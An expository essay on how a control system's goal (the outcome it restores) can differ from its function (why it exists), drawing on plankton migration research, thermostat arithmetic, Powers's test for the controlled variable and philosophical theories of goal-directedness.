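# Goal and function in control systems, and why they can come apart

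## Goals, functions and the parts of a control loop

A control system senses a variable, compares the reading with a set value and acts to reduce the difference. Examples include a room thermostat and the mechanism that keeps a person's temperature near 37 °C. The goal and function of such a system's behaviour are easy to confuse. The goal is the outcome that the behaviour restores, or keeps pursuing, when something disturbs the system. The function is the effect for which natural selection favoured the behaviour or for which somebody designed it. Often they are the same. When they differ, the system can reach its goal and still fail at its function.

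In the mid to late twentieth century, philosophers usually discussed goals and functions together. The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha (2022) observes in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that philosophers have since focused almost entirely on function, perhaps partly because cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, lost its standing.

### Wright's plankton

The philosopher Larry Wright's 1973 paper *Functions* gives an example of a behaviour whose goal differs from its function. Some freshwater plankton change their depth during the day. Wright took the goal of this behaviour to be a roughly constant light intensity around the animal, and said that experiments with artificial lights can establish this. He took the function to be stabilising the oxygen supply, which normally varies with sunlight.

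Harris's *The role of endogenous rhythms in vertical migration* describes work from 1955 in which Harris and Wolfe kept water fleas (*Daphnia*) in a tank of water clouded with Indian ink and photographed them while an overhead lamp brightened and dimmed to create an artificial day. The animals completed a full migration cycle each artificial day, provided it lasted at least two hours. Throughout the day, the light intensity at their average depth stayed constant.

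So Wright had good grounds for claiming that the goal is constant light, though later research complicates this. In *Two hundred years of zooplankton vertical migration research*, Bandara, Varpe and colleagues set out three hypotheses about how light controls the movement, each supported by a good deal of evidence. The isolume hypothesis, which matches Wright's account, says that the animals follow a preferred range of light intensities up and down. The absolute intensity hypothesis says that they start moving up or down when the light crosses a threshold, in an all-or-nothing response. The rate-of-change hypothesis says that they respond to how fast the light is changing relative to its present level, so they would not correct a slow enough drift. Strictly, the behaviour restores constant light only under the isolume hypothesis. Some species also rely on an internal clock. Copepods, a group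 of small crustaceans, kept migrating in continuous darkness. Constant light is therefore a fair summary of the goal in the tank experiments, but a less accurate one for migration in a lake.

The claim about oxygen has much weaker support. Okasha accepts Wright's general point but corrects the biology. Light is the main cue, avoiding predators is the leading explanation of the benefit, and keeping up the oxygen supply is unlikely to be the reason. The proposed benefits that Bandara and colleagues review include protection from ultraviolet radiation, metabolic savings and drifting to better feeding grounds, but not a steady oxygen supply. In some lakes the migration even takes the animals into water with less oxygen. Lass, Boersma and Spaak, in *How do migrating daphnids cope with fish predation risk in the epilimnion*, found that *Daphnia* balance the safety of deep water against the poor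 oxygen there. The animals also migrate where oxygen is plentiful. Dickerson, Jechow and colleagues (2026), in *High-resolution in situ imaging reveals size-specific moonlight responses*, lowered a camera through a clear German lake 70 times over four days and nights. They found no oxygen shortage at any depth, yet the plankton were deeper by day than by night, and the larger animals, which fish see most easily, sank again as a full moon rose.

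Some of the evidence that predators drive this migration dates from the spring of 1885, when large numbers of a copepod gathered by day near the surface of Loch Fyne in Scotland. Trawling had left few herring there. After trawling stopped and the herring came back, the daytime gatherings rapidly shrank. Bandara and colleagues also describe small copepods that migrate in reverse, up by day and down by night. Fish are less interested in these copepods, but larger plankton eat them, and those larger plankton go down by day to escape the fish. A theory based on predators predicts this reverse migration, which is hard to explain by ultraviolet light or metabolism because the animals swim up into the sun.

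The most direct evidence is chemical. Hahn, Effertz and colleagues (2019), in *5α-cyprinol sulfate, a bile salt from fish, induces diel vertical migration in Daphnia*, extracted the dissolved compounds from water in which roach had been living, separated the extract into six fractions and tested each one on *Daphnia* in tubes. Only one fraction made the animals move deeper by day. Its main constituent was a bile salt that fish need to digest fat and therefore cannot easily stop releasing. The purified substance worked at 100 picomolar, or one ten-billionth of a mole per litre. Such sensitivity to a by-product of fish digestion is hard to explain unless fish are a large part of why the behaviour evolved.

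Some findings don't fit the explanation that crustaceans migrate to escape fish. In *Impacts of hypoxia and planktivory*, Schmidt, Anderson and colleagues (2024) report that, contrary to their expectations, crustaceans migrated less as plankton-eaters became more abundant. *Effects of fish stocking and removal on plankton communities and trophic status* reports that in a Tatra Mountains lake with high oxygen at all depths, *Daphnia* moved deeper after the fish had declined, perhaps for food or perhaps because the water had cleared and let in more ultraviolet. The benefit of migrating may well differ from lake to lake. This matters less for Wright's purpose than it seems to, because neither escaping fish nor escaping ultraviolet is the same outcome as holding light constant.

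The correction changes the example in one respect. In Wright's version, oxygen only varies with light, whereas darkness helps protect the animal from fish, because fish hunt by sight. Even so, an animal can be in the dark without being safe. Some predators lie in wait and detect the small turbulence that a swimming crustacean makes, and a copepod that keeps perfectly to its preferred light can still swim into them.

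### Why a goal is not a function

Wright separated goals from functions for reasons that do not depend on the plankton example. Whether something has a certain goal depends on its behaviour, so to dispute that it has that goal, one looks at what it does. Many things have functions without behaving at all, such as a chair, which is for sitting on, or a windpipe, which is for carrying air. Okasha makes the same point with a stag's antlers, since it makes sense to ask what they are for but not what their goal is.

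Behaviour, too, can have a function without a goal. Wright's example is blinking. A blink wets and clears the surface of the eye, but it does not look like the pursuit of a goal, because the lid comes down and goes up again whether or not this cleans the eye.

In the encyclopedia article *Teleology* (1967), the philosopher Morton Beckner distinguished purposive activities from functions. An activity is purposive because something controls it so that it persists toward an end and adjusts to changing conditions. A process is a function because of its role in the life of the organism. Either criterion can apply without the other. Beckner counted mammals' temperature regulation as both, but the kidney's excretion of urine only as a function. His example of purposive activity without a function was a male moth flying toward the scent of a female. The flight is normally both purposive and useful,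 but if someone has put the scent on a surface covered with insecticide, the moth homes in just as competently and dies.

The distinction often goes unnoticed, partly because it makes no practical difference for many behaviours. In Okasha's example of a courting bird, "the function of the dance is to attract mates" and "the goal of the dance is to attract mates" seem to mean the same thing. The two words still differ slightly in grammar. The goal of a swallow's migration is also the swallow's goal in flying south, and people switch easily between the two phrases, but a behaviour's function can't always be attributed to the animal in this way.

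Philosophers, including Wright, have built competing theories of what makes behaviour goal-directed and what gives a trait its function. Working definitions are enough for the plankton case. A behaviour's goal is the outcome it restores under disturbance, and its function is the effect that explains why the behaviour exists.

### The parts of a control loop

The vocabulary for describing how a system restores an outcome comes from control engineering, and a room thermostat illustrates nearly all of it.

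The *sensor* in an older wall thermostat is a strip of two bonded metals. The strip bends as it warms because the metals expand by different amounts. The amount of bend is the *sensed signal*, the reading inside the controller. The dial fixes the *set-point*, the value at which the controller should hold that signal, such as 20 °C. The *comparison* happens at an electrical contact, which closes when the strip is cooler than the dial setting and opens when it is warmer. The gap between the signal and the set-point is the *error*. When the contact closes, the boiler fires, which is the system's *action*. A *disturbance* is any outside influence that would change the temperature if the controller did nothing, such as a cold night, an open window or a room full of guests. The *controlled variable* is the room temperature, which stays near 20 °C despite these disturbances.

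*Feedback* closes the loop. Heat from the radiators reaches the strip, the strip straightens, and the boiler shuts off. Engineers call this feedback negative because the action counteracts the error that triggered it. Positive feedback adds to any existing deviation.

Each part of the loop has its own function. As Matthew Tugby notes in *Teleology*, the function of a thermostat's metal strip is to gauge temperature. Like antlers, the strip has a function but no goal. Keeping the room at 20 °C is a goal of the whole arrangement.

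It is useful to distinguish the sensed signal from the controlled variable, because the controller has access only to the signal. If afternoon sun falls on the thermostat's casing, the strip warms and the controller detects no error, so the boiler stays off and the room goes cold.

*Loop gain* is the strength of the whole loop's response to an error. Suppose a heater, unlike an on-off boiler, gives out one kilowatt for every degree the room is below the set-point of 20 °C, and the room needs two kilowatts to stay at 20 °C when it is freezing outside. The room can never quite reach 20 °C, because at that temperature the heater would give out no heat. It settles a little under two degrees short. With a heater that gives out four kilowatts per degree, the shortfall drops to about half a degree. Higher gain leaves a smaller error, but a loop that reacts strongly and a little late may overshoot,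 correct too far the other way and start to swing back and forth.

The same terms fit the plankton, at least on the isolume hypothesis. The animal's light-sensitive organs are the sensor and swimming is the action. Water absorbs light, so swimming down reduces the light that reaches the animal, which closes the loop. Sunrise and passing clouds are disturbances. In Scientific American's *Greatest Migration on Earth Happens under Darkness Every Day*, the marine biologist Deborah Steinberg describes animals more than 300 metres down, where almost no light arrives, that shift by as much as 60 metres as clouds cross the sky. The fish chemical changes how much light the animal tolerates, much as turning the dial changes a thermostat's setting, but leaves the light itself unchanged. According to *Size-structured risk assessments govern Daphnia migration*, *Daphnia* that face no threat from fish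 or ultraviolet stay in the bright surface water, where most of the food is.

The loop described here contains light, a chemical trace of fish, and swimming, but no signal for the number of animals eaten. Natural selection acted on survival, which the loop does not measure.

### Purpose as feedback, and the clock that has none

The idea that feedback makes behaviour purposeful goes back to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a short essay by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. They wanted a classification of behaviour that would apply equally to animals and machines, so it had to refer only to what an object does in its surroundings, not to what it is made of. They called behaviour purposeful when it can be interpreted as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to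 some other object or event. They reserved the term "teleological" for purposeful behaviour in which the object's distance from the goal at each moment, its "margin of error", governs what it does next.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) uses as its model case a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, which corrects the torpedo's course using signals from the target. The paper also describes how such a mechanism can fail. If a machine chasing a moving light overshoots, it receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further on the other side, and swings in wider and wider arcs. The paper compares this with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in coordinating movement. These patients can sit still, but when they lift a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and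 the water spills.

They rejected the common view that all machines are purposeful, and one of their counterexamples was the clock. A clock is designed for a purpose and moves in an orderly way, but its movement doesn't work toward any final condition, and the hands continue past twelve. If an ordinary clock runs ten minutes slow, nothing in it detects and corrects the error. Similarly, a person may use a gun for a definite purpose, but reaching the target is not part of how the gun itself performs. Their oddest example is the roulette wheel, which its makers design specifically to favour no outcome.

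In Wright's terms, all three devices have functions but no goals. The clock is like the blink in this respect. Rosenblueth and colleagues had already used the clock to distinguish the purpose for which someone makes a thing from the purposefulness of what it does, though they were not writing about functions in the biologist's sense.

They wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, yet they divided purposeful behaviour into a kind with feedback and a kind without. A snake's strike at a frog belongs to the second kind, because it is too fast for the snake to correct by sight. To reconcile the two claims, they required only that some signal from the goal direct the behaviour at some time, which is a much weaker condition than steering by the error throughout. Their definition also soon drew criticism. In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, a reply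 to Professor Taylor, Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that there was little in the original essay to which Taylor did "not emphatically object".

Whatever its faults as a definition, the feedback account usefully separated two explanations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) describes. A feedback mechanism explains why an organism's activity keeps arriving at the same end, and natural selection explains why the organism has that mechanism. Selection can favour a mechanism for any benefit that regularly comes with what the mechanism holds steady, even if the mechanism does not sense that benefit.

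## How to find out what a behaviour is directed toward

If the goal of a behaviour is the outcome it restores under disturbance, an experimenter can find the goal by disturbing different outcomes and seeing which one the behaviour restores. Watching is not enough, because everything a person or animal does has many effects. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* gives the example of a Mr Smith walking down the street. He is getting nearer to the corner shop, taking exercise and wearing out his shoes, and his gait doesn't show which of these is his goal. If he turns round when told that the shop has run out of newspapers but a machine in the other direction still has some, he was probably going to buy a newspaper.

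The engineer William Powers developed this idea into a procedure called the test for the controlled variable. It is part of perceptual control theory, which he and two colleagues began working out in the 1950s. According to the theory, behaviour is how organisms control what they perceive. The test shows only which variable a system holds steady, and philosophers disagree about whether doing so amounts to having a goal.

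### The test, step by step

Powers (1989), in *A Cybernetic Model for Research in Human Development*, illustrated the test with a thought experiment. A passenger wants to know what the driver of a car is controlling on a straight, empty motorway on a windless day.

1. Guess which variable the system controls. The passenger guesses that it is the car's position in its lane. The guess has to name something that can vary. As Powers pointed out in *Controlled versus controlling; a tutorial* (1995), a person does not control a car but something about it, such as its speed, direction or cleanliness.
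2. Choose a disturbance that would change the variable. Turning the steering wheel slightly would do.
3. Predict how far the variable would move if nothing controlled it. At 55 miles per hour, even a small steady turn of the wheel soon takes a car out of its lane. The prediction has to allow for friction, weight and other passive resistance, or a heavy door would count as a control system.
4. Apply the disturbance and compare the result with the prediction. The passenger quietly pushes on the wheel, and the car stays in its lane. Powers wanted the actual effect to be at least ten times smaller than the predicted one.
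5. Check that the system can affect the variable and has to sense it. The passenger can feel the driver's arms pushing back. If the driver can no longer keep the car in its lane once something blocks the view of the road, the driver must have been relying on seeing where the car was.
6. Repeat the test with rival guesses.

The main alternative is that the driver controls the angle of the steering wheel, which also stayed steady when the passenger pushed. To test this, Powers imagined the passenger turning the wheel whenever the driver says "left" or "right". The driver no longer holds the wheel and cannot see it behind a sheet of cardboard. If the passenger adds small turns that the driver did not ask for, the driver still corrects them. The driver can do this without sensing the wheel's angle, so the angle is not the controlled variable.

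When a variable passes the test, the experimenter also learns its set-point, which need not be where the variable would settle by itself. Powers (1994), in *Perceptual Control Theory at 40*, gives the example of an adult who pushes down on the lighter child's end of a seesaw until the seesaw is level. Without the adult, the heavier child's end would stay on the ground. The adult could just as well hold the seesaw at another angle.

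### A thermostat in numbers

For a simple system, one can calculate how far a working control loop should hold a variable back from its predicted change. Suppose it is 5 °C outdoors and a thermostat's set-point is 21 °C. Without heating, the room would be as cold as the air outside. For every degree of error, the heater raises the room by 19 degrees, so the loop gain is 19. If T is the room's temperature and the sensor reads it correctly, then

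T = 5 + 19 × (21 − T)

Multiplying out gives 20T = 404, so the room settles at 20.2 °C. At that temperature the error is 0.8 degrees and the heater adds 19 × 0.8 = 15.2 degrees, which gives 5 + 15.2 = 20.2.

Suppose the outdoor temperature drops by 10 degrees, to −5 °C. If the heater's output stayed the same, the room would also cool by 10 degrees. With the loop working, 20T = −5 + 399 = 394, so the room settles at 19.7 °C. This is half a degree cooler than before, a twentieth of the predicted change. The same algebra shows that a loop with gain G reduces the effect of a disturbance to 1/(1 + G) of what it would be without the loop.

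The room's temperature has passed Powers's tenfold criterion easily. But so has the temperature of the sensor, which has been the same as the room's throughout. To separate them, put a small lamp beside the thermostat that warms the sensor by 4 degrees and has no noticeable effect on the room. The outdoor temperature is 5 °C again. The sensor now reads T + 4, so

T = 5 + 19 × (21 − (T + 4)) = 5 + 19 × (17 − T)

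This gives 20T = 328. The room settles at 16.4 °C and the sensor at 20.4 °C.

| Situation | Heater adds | Room | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C outdoors | 15.2 degrees | 20.2 °C | 20.2 °C |
| −5 °C outdoors | 24.7 degrees | 19.7 °C | 19.7 °C |
| 5 °C outdoors, lamp on | 11.4 degrees | 16.4 °C | 20.4 °C |

If nothing controlled the sensor's temperature, the lamp would raise it by 4 degrees. It rises by only 0.2, again a twentieth, so the sensor's temperature passes the test. The room's temperature fails it. The lamp doesn't affect the room directly, so without a controller the room would stay at 20.2 °C. Instead, the thermostat turns the heating down and the room cools by 3.8 degrees. Even severe cold weather could not have revealed this difference, because it changes both temperatures equally. The lamp over the *Daphnia* tank was useful for a similar reason, since it changed the light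 without changing the other things that come with daylight.

### Input and output

The lamp illustrates Powers's best-known claim, argued in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), that a control system controls its input (what it senses), not its output (what it does). When it turned colder outdoors, the thermostat's input changed by half a degree, while its output, the heating, rose from 15.2 to 24.7 degrees. The output had to vary that much to keep the input nearly constant. A car's cruise control is similar, according to *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*. It holds the speed steady by changing the fuel supply with every hill and headwind, so one can predict how long a journey will take but not how much fuel it will use.

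Engineers often describe a heating system as controlling its output. Powers (1993) attributed this to vocabulary in *The Dispute Over Control Theory*. Engineers use "output" for the quantity the customer wants to regulate, here the room's temperature, whereas Powers used it for the heat the furnace sends into the ducts. On either usage, the system regulates the room's temperature only to the extent that the sensor's reading depends on it. Designers therefore have to make the input depend strictly on the effect the user wants and protect it from all other influences (Powers, 1978), such as heat from a lamp beside the thermostat.

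Control of input also makes behaviour easy to misread. In the thermostat example, each degree of cold outdoors adds 0.95 degrees of heating. With a loop gain of 99, it would add 0.99. A plot of heating against outdoor temperature would be a straight line, but its slope would depend mostly on how much heating the house needs and very little on the controller. Powers called this a behavioural illusion. A psychologist who varies a stimulus and records the response may likewise be measuring the subject's surroundings.

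### Tracking experiments

Powers tested these ideas on people in six experiments, which he reported in 1978. A practised subject sat at a screen and moved a control stick, which shifted a short bar of light up or down. A computer added a slowly varying random disturbance to the bar's position. The subject could detect the disturbance only by watching the bar. A typical run lasted a minute.

When Powers asked subjects to keep the bar level with the centre of the screen, the bar typically strayed by about 2% of its full range, and the stick's movements were close to a mirror image of the disturbance. He estimated the loop gain at 30 or more, so only about 3% of the disturbance affected the bar's position. Across the experiments, the correlation between the disturbance and the stick's position was normally above 0.99, while the correlation of either one with the variable the subject was controlling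 was normally below 0.1. A researcher who inferred causes from correlations would have dismissed the bar's position as irrelevant, although the disturbance could reach the subject only by moving the bar.

The subjects chose the set-point themselves, and could hold the bar just as steadily at another height. When they moved it up and down in a slow rhythm, the bar kept its rhythm despite the disturbance, but the movements of the stick became irregular. In another experiment, Powers made the same stick movement three times as effective at the edges of the screen as at the centre. The subjects' movements changed to match, and the bar still strayed by only about 2%. Most subjects did not notice any difference. This was an example of the behavioural illusion, because a change in their surroundings had changed the pattern of their responses.

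A further experiment used the full test. The screen showed four bars side by side, each with its own random disturbance, and the stick moved all four at once, two of them in the opposite direction to the other two. The subject picked one bar and held it steady. Powers calculated how much each bar should vary if the stick's movements were unrelated to its disturbance, and compared this with how much it did vary. The resulting "stability factor" is zero for an uncontrolled variable and negative for one that varies less than expected. Controlled bars typically scored between −4 and −9. Uncontrolled ones ranged from −1 to +1 in short runs and came close to zero in ten-minute runs. Powers then covered bars with a strip of cardboard to check which ones the subject needed to see. Covering the chosen bar ended control of it, and covering the others had no effect.

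Subjects could also control less obvious things, such as the difference in height between two bars. The bars then wandered up and down together. An experimenter who tested only the position of each bar would have missed what the subject was controlling, so it matters a great deal which guesses the experimenter tests.

Powers described typical runs by practised subjects and did not report a sample size, so his results demonstrate the method better than they show how people in general behave. Mansell and Carey (2015), in *A perceptual control revolution?*, report that the psychologist Richard Marken replicated the findings with other variables, including position in two dimensions and relative distance. Marken also built computer models whose behaviour correlated very highly with that of the people tested. Mansell and Carey also describe work by Sergio Pellis and Heather Bell, who filmed rats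 and cockroaches protecting food from robbers. The animal with the food varied its movements but kept a minimum distance from the robber.

Distance may also explain some puzzling results about arm movements. *The Assessment and Modeling of Perceptual Control* (Mansell and Huddy, 2018) discusses a meta-analysis of 68 effects from experiments on whether people tend to bend the arm in response to pleasant things and straighten it in response to unpleasant ones. The overall effect was weak, and it reversed when straightening the arm counted as approach and bending it as avoidance. The meta-analysis concluded that participants were trying to keep unpleasant things further away than pleasant ones, whichever muscles this took. Distance is therefore a good candidate for the test, but an experimenter would still have to disturb it and see whether people restored it.

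### When the test is hard to interpret

Many variables change together, and if a disturbance changes all of them, an experimenter can't tell which one the system controls. Marken's model of how baseball fielders reach a ball, as Mansell and Carey describe it, controls how far the ball's image lies to one side of a central point on the retina and how fast the image moves. Wilson (2016), in *A Quick Review and Analysis of Perceptual Control Theory*, thinks the evidence favours a different variable, the shape of the path that the ball traces in the fielder's view. Yet Marken's model also produces straight paths of the kind Wilson has in mind, even though it doesn't control the path's shape. Finding that fielders keep the path straight therefore doesn't show which variables they control. To find out, an experimenter would need a disturbance that affects the shape of the path differently from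 the variables in Marken's model.

Sometimes such a disturbance exists but the subject can't counteract it. Suppose someone has to keep a cursor level with a moving target beside it. They might be controlling the vertical distance between the two or the slope of a line joining them. Moving the target and cursor further apart sideways changes the slope but not the vertical distance. A vertical gap of 1 cm gives a slope of about 27 degrees when they are 2 cm apart sideways, but only about 3 degrees when they are 20 cm apart. Someone who controls the slope would sense a much smaller error at the wider separation and correct it more weakly, so their tracking should get worse as the separation grows. An experimenter can simulate both kinds of control and see which simulation matches the person's movements better.

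An observer can easily mistake weak control for no control. Powers imagined a driver holding a car door open at 30 degrees against a steady pull of 5 kilograms. If the driver's arm exerts 1,000 grams of force for every degree of error, the door moves by 5 degrees. At 100 grams per degree, it moves by 50 degrees and ends up fully open, even though the driver is still controlling it in the same way. A system can also reach the limit of its output. If the heater in the thermostat example could add no more than 20 degrees, the room would fall to 15 °C when it was −5 °C outdoors, and every further degree of cold outdoors would cool the room by a full degree.

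The speed of the disturbance matters too. According to Marken's *The Study of Living Control Systems*, a control system works properly only if a higher loop gain goes with a slower response. A system that copes well with slow disturbances may therefore fail against rapid ones. A failed test shows only that the system did not control the variable against disturbances of that size and speed.

A set-point that changes during the test can also hide control. Suppose a timer turns the thermostat down from 21 to 16 °C on the same evening that the outdoor temperature drops from 5 to −5 °C. The room then cools by 5.25 degrees, and someone who didn't know about the timer would conclude that about half of the outdoor drop had reached the room. Living things change their own set-points. During a fever, the body's set-point rises, so a person who is already hotter than normal may shiver until they reach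 it. Experimenters can reduce the problem by recording what the variable does before the disturbance begins, as Powers did, and by varying the disturbance at random so that changes in the set-point are unlikely to coincide with it.

The test itself may change what a person is controlling. Powers expected that a driver who could no longer see the road would switch to holding the steering wheel steady. Mansell and Carey recommend unobtrusive measurements so that measuring does not become a disturbance.

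Finally, people and animals run many control loops at once, and some loops adjust the set-points of others. In another of Powers's examples, a driver reaches up to adjust the rear-view mirror. If someone nudged the driver's arm, the driver would resist, so the position of the hand would pass the test. But if someone moved the mirror, the hand would follow it. The driver controls the hand's position only to control where it is relative to the mirror, and wants to grasp the mirror only to get the car's rear window into view. All of these are goals. To find out how they are related, the experimenter can disturb one variable and see whether the driver lets another change in order to restore it.

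### Objections to perceptual control theory

One can use the test without accepting the theory, because Powers designed the test to make no assumptions about what is inside the organism. The theory, by contrast, treats nearly all behaviour as control of perceptions and arranges control loops in about ten levels, from the intensity of a sensation up to a person's concept of themselves. Powers openly admitted that this was speculative. He described the top level as "shaky ground indeed" and thought it mattered little whether his ten levels were correct. In 1993, he acknowledged that the theory was still a minority position.

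Wilson works in ecological psychology, which studies how animals use the information available in their surroundings. He accepts that behaviour depends on closed loops, but objects that perceptual control theory has no account of what information a particular task makes available, and so gives researchers no guidance on which variables to consider. Without such an account, he argues, they are only fitting models to data. His main example is a task in which people move both hands rhythmically. People who start with alternating movements tend to switch to symmetrical ones as they speed up. Marken built a model of the task but admitted that it does not reproduce this switch, and Wilson concludes that the model controls the wrong variables.

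Marken replied in the comments on Wilson's review that the theory's equations severely constrain its models, and that looking for controlled variables is itself a clear guide to discovery. He also doubted that Wilson's preferred model could reproduce any of the experiment's results. Even so, Wilson has identified a real gap. An experimenter can use the test to reject a wrong guess about the controlled variable, but has to think of the right one without its help.

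A separate dispute concerns self-efficacy, a person's confidence in their ability to do something. The psychologists Bandura and Locke defended the established view that it improves performance, and also objected to perceptual control theory more generally. The theory's supporters expect confidence to harm performance when it makes people pay less attention to their errors. Mansell and Carey cite experiments by Jeffrey Vancouver in which raising people's confidence made them do worse at an analytical game. This result supports one prediction of the theory but is little evidence for or against its larger claims.

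Wilson also doubts that control requires an internal representation of the goal. The test can't resolve this because, as Powers noted, an outside observer can measure the controlled variable and the level at which the organism holds it but can only infer the signals inside. The observer can therefore misidentify the controlled variable. If someone had tested the thermostat only in cold weather, the room's temperature would have passed the test. Likewise, a variable that an animal seems to control may only usually correlate with what the animal senses.

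## What it takes for a system to have a goal

Philosophers disagree about what gives a system a goal. Four cases bring out their differences.

- A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom wherever it starts, and rolls back if somebody pushes it.
- A salmon swims toward the stream where it hatched, but the stream has dried up.
- A tadpole grows into a frog.
- A mammal's kidneys and muscles keep the water content of its blood near 90%. This helps to keep the animal alive, so either outcome could be the goal.

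The disagreement affects whether a system's goal and function can differ. If the goal depends only on what the system does now, the two can differ, because the function may depend on something else, such as past selection. They have less room to differ if past selection or a designer's purpose also helps determine the goal.

### Plasticity, persistence and orthogonality

On the systems view, a system has a goal because of how its parts work together, whether or not it is alive. Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel developed this view from the cybernetics of the 1940s. Nagel, a philosopher of science, gave two signs of a goal. Behaviour is *plastic* if it can reach the same outcome by different paths or from different starting points. It is *persistent* if, within limits, it adjusts to changes that would otherwise prevent the outcome. His main example was the water content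 of blood. When a mammal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it, until the level returns to about 90%.

Persistence and plasticity both come in degrees. In 2020, Lee and McShea proposed a way to measure them, which Nahas and Sachs report in *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?* Persistence is measured by how much more likely than chance a system is to move toward the goal after a disturbance. Plasticity is measured by how much longer the system's path becomes when it starts farther away.

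The marble is also plastic and persistent. Nagel accepted that almost any process that restores an equilibrium would meet these two conditions, which would make the concept useless. He therefore added a third condition, *orthogonality*, which requires the variables that govern the system to be independent, so that, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment.

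The philosopher Mark Bedau argues in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that orthogonality can't distinguish goal-directed systems from systems like the marble. Because it is unclear which variables have to be independent, he tests six versions of the condition, mostly on pendulums, which return to rest much like the marble.

1. At least two independent variables govern the system. A plain pendulum fails, but one that hangs from a rubber band passes if the band's length changes with the temperature. The rubber band hardly gives it a goal.
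2. At least two independent forces restore the outcome. A steel pendulum above a magnet passes, because gravity and magnetism both pull it back.
3. The restoring forces are independent but coordinated. This excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood and not to each other.
4. The restoring forces are independent of the disturbing forces. This excludes most real goal-directed systems, which work by matching one to the other.
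5. The two would be independent if the system itself did not connect them. Nagel's example was the governor of a steam engine, a pair of spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up and so regulate it. Once someone unhitches the governor, any engine speed can go with any spread of the arms. But the marble also stops returning once someone shatters the bowl.
6. The connection between disturbance and restoration is not simple and direct. Bedau imagines a pendulum with a balloon, a rubber band and an electromagnet that runs on power from a distant waterfall. The number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge sets the temperature of the rubber band. The connection is now very indirect, but the pendulum still has no goal.

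The fifth version comes closest to how an experimenter would separate the marble from a thermostat. The test for the controlled variable takes passive resistance into account, and the marble's return is already predictable from gravity and the shape of the bowl. The experimenter still has to decide what counts as passive. This is easy for a thermostat, because the experimenter can hold the heater's output fixed and leave the rest of the house alone. The marble has no separate output to hold fixed, and no sensor that could give a false reading when warmed by a lamp. So the definition of a control system excludes the marble and the pendulums. Bedau remarks that accounts based on feedback loops face similar objections, but he doesn't develop them there.

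### Does a goal have to benefit anything?

Bedau himself argues that the marble lacks a goal because its behaviour is of no value to anything. He imagines a creature whose sense of balance depends on an organ like a marble in a bowl, and people who use a marble and bowl to check whether a surface is stable. The physics is the same in these cases, but in his view the marble now belongs to a goal-directed system because something benefits from its behaviour. The beneficiary must have interests of its own. Water is good for a plant because it makes the plant healthier, but it is not good for the vortex in a draining bath, even though the vortex needs water to continue.

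One might reply that the marble has simply become part of something more complex. Bedau answers that a complex solar system could also contain a simple equilibrium system without either having a goal. Another objection is that people project values onto nature. Bedau says that they would then project goals as well, so the link between goals and value would remain. He adds that whether a plant is flourishing is a fairly uncontroversial question of fact. His account could also be circular if what is good for a thing depends on its natural function. Bedau replies that there are other theories of value, and that two concepts can depend on each other and still be informative.

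The balance organ is better evidence for a conclusion about functions than for one about goals. The marble in it has a function, as the metal strip in a thermostat does, but it is the whole creature that has the goal of staying upright.

A thermostat in an abandoned house is also a problem for the value condition, because it still holds the rooms at 21 °C although nobody benefits. Bedau allows for such cases by requiring only that a suitable person believed or intended the behaviour to be valuable, but the account then depends on the designer's purpose. *Daphnia* meet the value condition more easily. Their migration benefits them by keeping them away from fish, so its goal can be constant light even if constant light is not itself the benefit.

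*The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2022) defines a goal without appealing to value. An *attractor* is a state or pattern toward which a system moves from a range of starting conditions, and a goal is an attractor far from equilibrium, which roughly means that the system needs a flow of energy or matter to keep going. A marble at rest needs no such flow, so the definition excludes it, contrary to Bedau's claim that only value can do so. The vortex in the bath does need a flow, so it seems to have a goal, which Bedau would reject.

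### Programs and wants

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr held that a goal-directed process is guided by an evolved program inside the organism and has an endpoint that stops it. He called such processes *teleonomic*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Colin Pittendrigh coined the word in 1958 to avoid any suggestion of Aristotle's final causes. By "program" Mayr mostly meant instructions in DNA, though he allowed that learning could modify some programs. The program exists before the process begins, so the endpoint does not have to cause the events that lead to it.

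This account handles the first three cases well. No program guides the marble. The salmon's program still specifies its home stream after the stream has dried up, and the tadpole's program specifies a frog. Nagel objected that nobody can observe the program, so people must judge goals in some other way. Okasha finds this unconvincing, because how people recognise a goal is a different question from what makes something a goal. Nagel also pointed out that the knee reflex follows a program without seeming to have a goal.

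The more serious problem is that the genome is not a fixed set of instructions. Okasha notes that gene activity often depends on conditions in the environment. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, describe experiments by the biologist Michael Levin on flatworms. After a worm's head and tail are cut off, changing the electrical state of the remaining body can make it grow a head at each end. If both heads are then cut off, two grow back, although the genes have not changed, so the genes alone do not specify the worm's final form.

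Mayr's account requires the program to have evolved by selection, but goal and function can still differ. For example, selection could have favoured a program for *Daphnia* that specifies a level of light and includes nothing about fish.

Andrew Woodfield started instead from human beings. On his intentional view, the core idea of having a goal is wanting something, and other processes count as goal-directed if an inner state sufficiently like wanting produces them. People can want things that do not exist, so a salmon with a state of this kind can have the goal of reaching a stream that isn't there. The account is harder to apply to the tadpole, because Nagel saw no useful sense in which its genetic material resembles a belief or a desire, and Okasha agrees. Woodfield's account doesn't require any particular history, so an animal could want something that selection did not favour.

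### Implicit and explicit goals

Separating two kinds of goal resolves some of this disagreement. A system has an *implicit* goal if its behaviour converges on an outcome from many conditions, as a matter of cause and effect. It has an *explicit* goal if it represents the outcome and acts on that representation. The test for the controlled variable is a test for implicit goals.

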